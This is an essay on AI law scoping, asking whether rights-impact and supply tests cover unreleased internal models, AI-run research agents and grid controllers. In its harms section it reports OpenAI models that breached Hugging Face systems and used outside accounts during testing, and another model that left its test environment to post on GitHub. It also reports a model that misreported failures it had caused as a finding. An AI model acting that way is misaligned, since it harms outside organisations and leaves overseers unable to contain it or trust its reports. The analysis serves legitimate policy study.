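# Rights-impact tests in AI law and the AI systems that never face the public

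## How a law decides which AI systems it covers

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to define which systems, companies or activities it governs. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to cover a system if it affects somebody's job, loan or medical treatment, if a company puts it on the market, or if a company offers it to the public. Regulations for ordinary products use similar conditions, and these work reasonably well for AI products. A chatbot with a million users, for example, will meet at least one of them.

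Three kinds of AI system may meet none of the rights-impact tests that laws use to decide which systems they cover. An AI company can keep its strongest model for its own staff, a power company can let software run its network, and the leading AI companies now have AI systems do much of the research behind new AI systems. It is a practical question whether the laws of the United States, the European Union and China, as they stand in December 2026, leave these systems out. The question has looked more pressing since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

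Some AI laws miss systems that never face the public, others cover them partially, and a few cover them fully on paper. A law misses them when its coverage depends entirely on an effect on a person or on service to the public, since a model used only by a company's engineers doesn't serve the public or decide anyone's loan application. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act with two state laws and one federal bill in the US, as all four stood in January 2026. Coverage in the EU is partial. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering a company's use of its own system as well as a sale, which brings in a good deal of in-house AI, but as requiring the detailed reports on the most powerful models only when a company puts the model on the market. California and New York have gone furthest, with laws that explicitly mention internal use and require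 large developers to report on it.

On paper, both state laws attach a duty to "extensive" internal use, but neither defines how much use is extensive. The state also receives the company's summaries without the evaluation data behind them and has no independent way to check them.

A law's coverage also depends heavily on how one reads the word "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than twenty enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and finds that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. AI law therefore does not simply ignore unreleased systems, though courts might read the word more narrowly.

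### The parts of a scoping rule

Lawyers usually divide the scope of a law into what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sets out this division and focuses on the "what", which is already difficult. For AI, it helps to divide the rule slightly differently, into the object it covers, the threshold, the trigger and the exemptions.

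Suppose a town requires an inspection of every swimming pool deeper than 1.2 metres before it opens to paying guests, but exempts hospital therapy pools. The object of this rule is a swimming pool, the threshold is a depth of 1.2 metres, the trigger is opening to paying guests, and the exemption is for hospital therapy pools. If a firm builds a three-metre pool in its basement for its staff to use free of charge, the pool is a covered object, it exceeds the threshold, and no exemption applies. Still, nobody inspects it, because it never opens to paying guests. The trigger excludes staff pools, though the town council may never have decided to exclude them or noticed that it had.

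A scoping criterion is the condition that decides whether a law covers a system, company or activity. A trigger is the event that makes a duty begin, such as a sale, first use, an incident or a release. Release here means making a model or system available to anyone outside the company that developed it. Confusing scoping criteria with triggers is often harmless, but the difference matters for unreleased systems, because a law can cover a company without its duties ever being triggered. Kwon and Casper found this pattern in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. The bill covers developers of advanced AI broadly and requires them to hand over code and training data on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody.

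Thresholds and exemptions go wrong in more familiar ways, by covering too much or too little. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it brings in cases that don't need regulation, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. The term "AI" is over-inclusive, since most definitions of it include programs that play board games. Schuett recommends leaving the term out of the law's scope and naming the sources of risk instead: a technique such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world. This is good advice, but much of the difficulty remains, because someone still has to find out which techniques, applications and capabilities a company has in-house.

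It is hardest to tell whether a law covers an AI system when the system never leaves the company. Schuett lists practicability among the requirements for a legal definition, meaning that people should be able to tell with little effort, from information they typically have, whether a case falls under it. Customers, journalists and competitors can all examine a product on the market, but a regulator that wants to know whether an unreleased model crosses some threshold has to ask the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator may have no authority to demand the facts until it has shown that the law covers the company, which it cannot show without those facts. They also describe a recurring trade-off in drafting such rules. A condition about what a system does will track the risk well but forces the regulator to rely on the company's account, while a numerical limit is easier to verify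 but may track the risk badly.

AI laws use three kinds of test to decide which systems they cover. A rights-impact test covers a system whose output affects a person's rights, safety or access to services. A supply test covers a system that someone sells, releases or offers to others as a service. The third kind of test is based on properties of the model or its developer, such as the company's revenue or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). These properties are the same whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses the model.

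### Three kinds of system that may fall outside

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition but exclude tools still under construction. A tool in daily use counts even if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

A model deployed internally can differ a good deal from the version customers get. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may grant these versions wider access rights (what a system is permitted to read, change, run or command). Kwon and Casper compare a public chatbot, which cannot run code on its maker's servers, with an internal research system, which might read the firm's private code, alter experimental code and start a training run.

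Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment covers systems of any size. They note that a company can also use small, specialised systems internally, even off-the-shelf ones, but they set most of these aside as unlikely to do severe harm. Off-the-shelf software fits their definition poorly, since the organisation that uses it did not develop it. A hospital that runs a vendor's software behind its own firewall, for example, is not engaged in internal deployment in the strict sense. The vendor has already released the product, so any legal duties that come with a sale have already begun.

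AI-run research means AI systems designing, running or evaluating the experiments that produce later AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing an experiment (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running it and watching for failures, and analysing the results, which suggest new ideas. AI involvement can range from a model suggesting hypotheses to a scientist who asks for them, to a team of artificial researchers carrying the work through from idea to result. A legal definition has to set a threshold somewhere in this range, and it is not obvious where.

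AI systems now do some of the research at AI companies, and their share is growing. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps, using software tools) for every workday of human labour. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that the figure was 5.7 by November.

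People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that its model Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing what to aim for. But the human share of the work is shrinking. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve.

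An AI system controls infrastructure when it issues commands that operate physical or digital infrastructure, such as a power grid or a cloud platform. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity and leaves an engineer to decide which power stations to start only gives advice. If the program starts the power stations itself, it controls infrastructure, even if an engineer is in the room and can switch it off.

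Internal deployment, AI-run research and infrastructure control overlap, but each can occur without the others. A model that drafts contracts for an AI company's legal department is deployed internally but does no research. A start-up that rents a publicly available model and has it design training experiments is doing AI-run research without internal deployment. A grid operator that buys its control software from a vendor has only infrastructure control. An AI company whose own unreleased agents run experiments and allocate the computing cluster for them arguably has all three. A law that covers one kind may therefore miss another, and evidence that it misses one doesn't show that it misses the rest.

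### The four test systems

Four hypothetical systems, each with fixed facts, make it possible to hold different laws to the same cases.

The lab assistant is a general-purpose model, able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, that its developer has never released. Training it took 6 × 10^25 operations. Staff in California and Dublin use it for drafts, summaries and code, and it runs no experiments of its own. The company has $2 billion in annual revenue. The example uses this compute figure because it falls between two thresholds lawmakers have set, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The revenue matters because some laws put heavier duties on large firms, and the two offices bring the model within reach of both American and European law.

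The research agents are 1,000 copies of that same model, which design and run training experiments for its successor. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, so 1,000 is a modest number. Because the agents are copies, they have the same training compute and developer revenue as the lab assistant. A law that relies on those two numbers has to treat the assistant and the agents alike. To tell them apart, it would need a condition about their work or access rights.

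The grid controller balances supply and demand across a regional power network without a human approving each command. It is specialised software, trained with far less compute than either threshold above. Its operator may have built it or bought it from a vendor. Where a law applies differently to those two versions, both results count.

The hiring screener, which ranks job applicants for an employer, is the comparison case. Lawmakers had systems like it in mind when they wrote rights-impact tests, and any adequate test should cover it.

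| Test system | Internal deployment? | AI-run research? | Infrastructure control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab assistant | Yes | No | No |
| Research agents | Yes | Yes | Not on these facts |
| Grid controller | Only if the operator built it | No | Yes |
| Hiring screener | Only if the employer built it | No | No |

The employer in the last row writes its own screener and uses it only in its own personnel office. This is internal deployment, like the AI company's use of its lab assistant, but the screener ranks outside applicants who have a great deal at stake. A system can therefore affect people outside a company without ever being released. A supply test could miss the screener, while a rights-impact test would cover it from the first applicant.

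## How systems that are never released can cause harm

An employer's in-house hiring screener harms people by making decisions about them, so a rights-impact test can cover it. The lab assistant and the research agents don't make decisions about identifiable people, but systems like them can still do harm in at least four ways. They can damage other organisations' systems from inside the lab. Outsiders can steal them or employees can misuse them. They can speed up AI research beyond what anyone outside the lab can see or prepare for. They can also give whoever controls them considerable power over everyone else.

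The evidence for these harms is uneven. One of them, damage to another company, occurred in July 2026. Outside researchers have measured a speed-up at one AI company, though a speed-up isn't itself a harm. Concerns about theft, insider misuse and concentration of power are still based mostly on argument.

### How internal versions differ from public ones

Companies usually train a public model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict what customers may do with it. They often relax these protections for their own staff. Kwon and Casper give three reasons: the company knows who its staff are, it controls the environment they work in, and a model that refuses less is more useful to them. Some research requires relaxed protections. For example, a team testing how well a model can attack computer systems will learn little if the model refuses the task.

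Staff also have more control over the model than customers do. A customer reaches it through an interface that limits, meters and logs each request. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to new tools or let it call on other AI systems. Kwon and Casper argue that once a system can direct other systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs, no single checkpoint will detect the combined risk. Suppose one of the research agents edits a testing program, another uses that program to score a new model, and a third uses the score to choose the next training run. A reviewer who looks at any one of these agents may see nothing wrong. The company can also retrain an internal system every week, since no customers depend on a stable version, so a safety assessment from January may be out of date by March.

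Outsiders see very little of this unless the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors on site have live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must send the regulator their trial protocols before testing starts. So regulators already oversee some companies' work before there is a product to sell.

These differences are tendencies, and some of them make the internal version less risky. A company can identify its employees, so they are easier to hold to account than anonymous customers, and it is free to monitor its internal systems more closely than its public ones.

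### Damage to other organisations

Staff give a system a task and enough access to act on it, often with the usual safeguards off. The system pursues the task in a way the staff did not intend, the barriers around it fail, and the effects reach an organisation that never bought the system or agreed to be involved. No one has released the system or used it to make a decision about a person.

In July 2026, a combination of OpenAI's models, including a research prototype that the company never meant to release, compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. According to OpenAI (2026), all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on the narrow goal of solving the test. The combination also included a model with a product name, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on all the models for the test. The configuration may therefore have mattered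 as much as the fact that one model was unreleased.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. The company disclosed it on 16 July, according to the software developer Simon Willison. At that point Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed the unusual activity on their side, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It added on 28 July that the prototype was for internal use only, and that the models had also used accounts on four other services in the same episode.

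Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices investigating events that ran from 26 June to 13 July. Their findings came out on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), so the public waited more than six weeks after the episode ended for an independent account. METR has since argued that a thorough investigation needs far more access. According to The Decoder, its requirements include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for signs of similar behaviour.

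The damage seems to have been limited. According to the email-security company Paubox, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. A less capable victim might have noticed later or not at all. The case was not entirely isolated. Axios reports that a day before its announcement, OpenAI had described pausing another pre-release model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

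In its later technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is encouraging because a remedy already existed, but it also means that the company's own testing lacked a protection that applied to customers' use of the models. Whether the EU's AI Act applied to the incident is in dispute.

One incident shows that harm can happen this way, but it provides little evidence of how often it will happen or how bad it could get. The same sequence of events would do more damage if it ended at a hospital, and the grid controller could cause a blackout without leaving its operator's network.

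### Theft and insider misuse

A trained model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model behaves. Someone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model anywhere, without the company's filters and monitoring. A thief who takes a "helpful-only" version also has no refusals to remove. A duty that begins with release does not apply, because the company has not made the model available to anyone. The company may also not know for some time that a copy exists.

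An insider can cause harm without taking anything. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could turn an internal system towards harmful goals, either on purpose or by accident through badly written instructions. An employee of the lab assistant's developer might use it to prepare an attack on a former employer. The victim would be outside the company, and the assistant would still have made no decision about anyone's job or loan.

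All of this is argument so far. Kwon and Casper describe insider misuse as a possibility but cite no actual case. The Hugging Face incident is only indirectly relevant. OpenAI responded by deactivating and encrypting the prototype and cutting off researchers' access to it, and its technical report sets out plans to harden the research network. These steps also make theft and insider misuse harder, and OpenAI evidently thought its security could be improved. But barriers that failed to contain a model might still stop a thief, since the two problems call for somewhat different defences.

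A fair objection is that keeping a model inside a company reduces misuse overall. A few thousand employees have access to it instead of many millions of customers, and publishing the weights would give thieves what they would otherwise have to steal. How much theft matters then depends on how far the internal model is ahead of publicly available ones. A stolen model that is two months ahead gives the thief a brief advantage, while one that is two years ahead could be very dangerous. Outsiders generally don't know how far ahead the internal model is.

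### Faster progress than outsiders can follow

When AI systems do part of the research, the next model arrives sooner. Its developer can use it to help build its successor while outsiders are still studying an older model. Regulators, software companies and safety researchers have less time to prepare for each new capability, and may not realise how much less. Periodic reporting also becomes less effective, because if progress doubles in speed, a quarterly report to a regulator has to cover as much change as a half-yearly report did before.

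The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staffing, and staff survey results. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

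METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. This score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

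METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guessed that AI's own contribution accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a believable reason.

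The assessment also gives some idea of how much outsiders had been missing. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once in the spring and otherwise continued at the same rate. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue for that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating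 AI development amid slowdown calls*. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, and an outsider would have had trouble telling when the company reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A company can therefore meet such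 a threshold on the basis of a forecast that only its own staff can make.

Results from Epoch AI suggest that the models are less capable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's work and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

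In an earlier round of the same tests, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who trusted that result would have lost time because of the AI's help.

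METR and Epoch mostly measured different things, so their results need not contradict each other. METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear answers, while Epoch's tasks involve a lot of judgement. Epoch AI likewise warned in an earlier analysis that work whose results are hard to check may not have sped up as much as benchmark scores. A model can also accelerate research without replacing a researcher, if people catch its mistakes quickly enough. Epoch has handed over part of its routine chart-making to a model that usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. METR accepts that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers told it that they saw early signs of such contributions.

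Better evidence about speed would not settle whether faster research causes harm, because it can bring forward medicines and defences against attack as well as weapons. The argument for harm is that some dangers begin as soon as a capability exists, while people still have to agree on defences, pay for them and install them, and faster research doesn't speed up those steps much. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. If that is right, the time to prepare will keep shrinking, though nobody has yet traced a particular injury or loss to this lost time.

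### Power for whoever holds the system

A company with a much better model than anyone else's could gain a large advantage without selling access to it. It could have the model plan its business strategy, study its users or look for weaknesses in rivals' software, and then spend the proceeds on the next model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that keeps people on its platform longer by using a system with full access to data on their behaviour, emotional responses and social connections. Each of the system's choices may be trivial, such as which post to show next, so a test that looks for a serious decision about one person could easily miss the combined effect.

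Kwon and Casper also argue that how a company uses its best models internally today helps determine which systems the public gets later, and when. Companies often fix a public product after criticism, but outsiders cannot criticise an internal choice they have never heard of.

An organisation that wants to do something harmful normally needs many people to go along with it, and some of them may refuse, resign or call a journalist. If a thousand AI research agents can do the work instead, the people in charge need fewer colleagues to agree. The same is true of a government agency with its own unreleased system, or of a small group within a company if that group controls access to the system.

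There is little evidence for concentration of power. METR's data show a gap between internal and public models, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. This is evidence that AI companies have greater means than the public, but not that any of them has used those means to gain lasting control over a market or a government.

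Much depends on whether a lead in AI grows or fades. It could grow if the best model is also the best at AI research, because the leading company would then improve fastest. It could fade if rivals copy the important ideas, and Anthropic's reason for its redactions suggests that the company takes this possibility seriously. Keeping the best model off the market costs a company sales, which is a strong reason to release it within months. But the lost sales matter less once the model is valuable for improving its successors, and a company might then decide to sell only its second-best system.

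## Effects on a person's rights or access to services as the test

American and European rule-makers have produced several similar rights-impact tests for systems like the hiring screener. The tests differ in how much the AI's output must influence a decision, whether the output must concern a particular person, and which organisations must comply.

### The federal government's tests

In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper with no legal force. It covered automated systems with the "potential to meaningfully impact" the American public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. This wording is loose because a potential impact is enough, even without a decision about a particular person. Most of its examples were systems such as hiring software and credit scoring, but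 it also listed electrical grid controls.

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued binding rules for federal agencies in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The memo cited the Blueprint only as an optional source of good practice and defined two classes of its own. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for what an agency decided or did about a particular person or organisation, and this had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A program that controls a dam was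 plainly safety-impacting, even though it makes no decision about a specific individual.

The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It has a single class, "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

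- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The policy analyst Quinn Anex-Reis, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, expected agencies to find a single class significantly easier to administer because they have only one determination to make. The merger also removed the requirement that a decision concern a specific individual or entity. M-24-10 covered decisions with the *potential* to affect safety, and the new definition leaves that word out. It probably still covers risks that haven't yet caused harm, because M-25-21 elsewhere describes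 high-impact AI as AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed".

The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and pre-employment screening for federal jobs. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the list dropped two earlier entries, on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give affected people a timely human review. If an agency can't comply, it must stop using the AI, although its chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.

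M-25-21 therefore covers much more than rights, but it binds only federal agencies. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, would have to presume that the grid controller is high-impact. A private utility running the same software would have no duty under the memo.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's law binds private organisations. The state passed its first version in 2024 to regulate the use of AI in decisions about access to jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). That version never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May.

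The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, concerns technology that processes personal data and computes an output which someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law covers this technology only if it "materially influences" a "consequential decision". To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a minimal factor in it and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A consequential decision concerns a consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. It can also concern prices or terms harsh enough to shut the consumer out of one of these domains. Employees and job applicants count as consumers.

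An organisation that uses a covered system must notify the person affected before the decision. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has thirty days to explain what part the system played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, however, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date. The meaning of "materially influence" is also unsettled. The attorney general issued interim draft rules on 6 October that include a presumption about it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw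 (2026) asked for a narrower presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

California's privacy regulator has rules that start on the same day but have a much higher threshold for coverage. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the screener's ranking, weighs it against other information and has the authority to overrule it, California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's still do as long as the ranking makes a difference.

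### The European tests

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that make an AI system "high-risk" if its provider (roughly, the organisation that develops it) intends the system for them. Apart from an entry on critical infrastructure, the list concerns the treatment of people: biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Some entries apply even if the system makes no decision. For example, the list includes software that watches students for cheating during an exam, even if a teacher decides what to do about it.

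Article 6(3) then filters out systems on the list that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that don't materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for odd patterns, or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify, so the filter almost certainly doesn't remove the hiring screener. Providers apply the filter themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the registration of filtered systems, but a provider must still document its reasoning before it supplies the system or puts it to use, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

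The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. M-25-21's test is therefore the only American or EU test described here that is operating in December 2026.

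The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers activities in the life cycle of AI systems that have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It binds the states that ratify it, and affects companies only through the measures those states take. A state must apply the convention to its own authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other private companies, it must "address" the risks, but may choose its own measures instead of applying the convention's detailed obligations.

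| Instrument | Whom it binds | What must be at stake | How the AI must matter | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (2022) | Nobody | The public's rights, opportunities or access | Potential for a meaningful impact | Never binding |
| M-24-10 (2024) | Federal agencies | A specific person's or entity's rights or access; or safety | Principal basis for a decision; for safety, also direct action | Replaced in 2025 |
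| M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | Rights, access, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets | Principal basis for a decision or action | Now |
| Colorado's law | Organisations doing business in Colorado | A consumer's access or terms in seven domains | More than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome | From 1 January 2027 |
| California's rules | Larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data | Provision or denial of services in five domains | Substantially replaces human decision-making | From 1 January 2027 |
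| Annex III, except infrastructure | Providers and deployers | People's treatment in the listed areas | Intended for a listed use, and not filtered out | From 2 December 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Potential to interfere | For its parties, once in force |

### What these tests do well

Rights-impact tests respond to harms that have already happened. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool, built in-house, that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud automatically. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these cases and found that about 93% involved no fraud. By comparison, much of the case for regulating unreleased models still rests on argument and a single well-documented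 incident.

These tests also do not cover most software. Colorado's law excludes spell-checkers, spam filters, calculators and tools that only summarise or draft text for human review. Without such limits, a small firm that used AI to edit its emails might need a compliance officer.

These tests are also fairly practical to apply. An employer knows whether it uses software to rank applicants, so it can tell whether the law covers it without measuring any technical property of the model. A rejected applicant who receives a notice can complain to the attorney general. An unreleased model generates no such notices, so a regulator that relies on complaints is unlikely to hear about it.

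### The argument that lab systems fall outside

The case for a gap can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rights-impact test covers a system only if its output is a main basis for a decision that affects someone.
2. The lab assistant and the research agents produce no such output.
3. Rights-impact tests therefore do not cover the lab assistant or the research agents.

If a federal agency wrote the hiring screener for its own vacancies, M-25-21 would presume it to be high-impact. The memo would apply even if the screener never left the personnel office, because it covers AI that an agency develops as well as AI that it buys. A private employer would have no duties under the memo, but if it did business in Colorado, the state's law would cover the screener from January. That law's exclusion for internal use only takes the employer out of the definition of a "developer", whose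 main duty is to send documentation to the system's users. The employer is still a "deployer" and has to notify applicants.

By contrast, M-25-21 doesn't apply to the lab assistant, because its developer is a private company. If a federal agency had built the assistant, the agency would have to list its use in an annual inventory, which the memo requires even for AI that isn't high-impact. The agency would have to test the assistant and assess its impact only if officials relied on its output for something significant. Colorado's law doesn't cover the assistant either, even if the company has an office in Denver, because the assistant's drafts, summaries and code don't normally feed into decisions about individuals. The research agents are even further outside the law's scope, since they work on training experiments and not on people's applications.

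However, the premise about what the tests require is too broad. In Colorado, an output only has to be more than a minimal factor that affects the outcome of a decision, not its main basis. M-25-21 does require the output to be a principal basis, but the decision can concern public safety, infrastructure or strategic assets and need not affect an identifiable person. The test in the Council of Europe's convention doesn't mention decisions. A rights test therefore doesn't have to leave this gap. The gap remains because the broader tests bind agencies and states, while Colorado's law and the individual-facing entries of Annex III, which bind companies, are narrower.

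What lab systems produce depends on how people use them. Suppose a manager at the AI company asks the lab assistant to rank candidates for a job in Denver. The assistant is now screening candidates, so Colorado's law covers it for that decision. The EU might go further. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft guidance from the European Commission would treat multi-purpose AI systems as high-risk unless their documentation, marketing and contract terms consistently exclude high-risk uses. An unreleased assistant has no marketing or customer contracts. If the company's internal documents don't exclude hiring uses either, the assistant might count as high-risk, provided the Act covers its in-house use.

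Such coverage would do little about the dangers of internal models. The company would owe candidates a notice, or would have to manage the assistant's risks as a recruitment tool. Neither duty has much to do with whether the model can break out of a test environment. All these laws classify a system by its purpose or its use. Annex III looks at what the provider intends, and Colorado's law looks at what the deployer does with the output. A test based on purpose will tend to miss a system that does something outside its purpose, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July, which nobody had intended or used them for.

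The test might cover the research agents if it counted indirect effects. The agents evaluate new models, and the company may rely on their scores when it decides whether to release one to millions of people. Their output would then be a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on public safety, which is close to the wording of M-25-21. This reading is plausible, and if a federal agency ran the agents, its chief AI officer ought to consider it. But it is hard to decide which indirect effects to count. The software that schedules the experiments and the spreadsheet that tracks their cost also influence the release. A test that counted every upstream contribution would lose its main advantage, which is that it excludes ordinary software.

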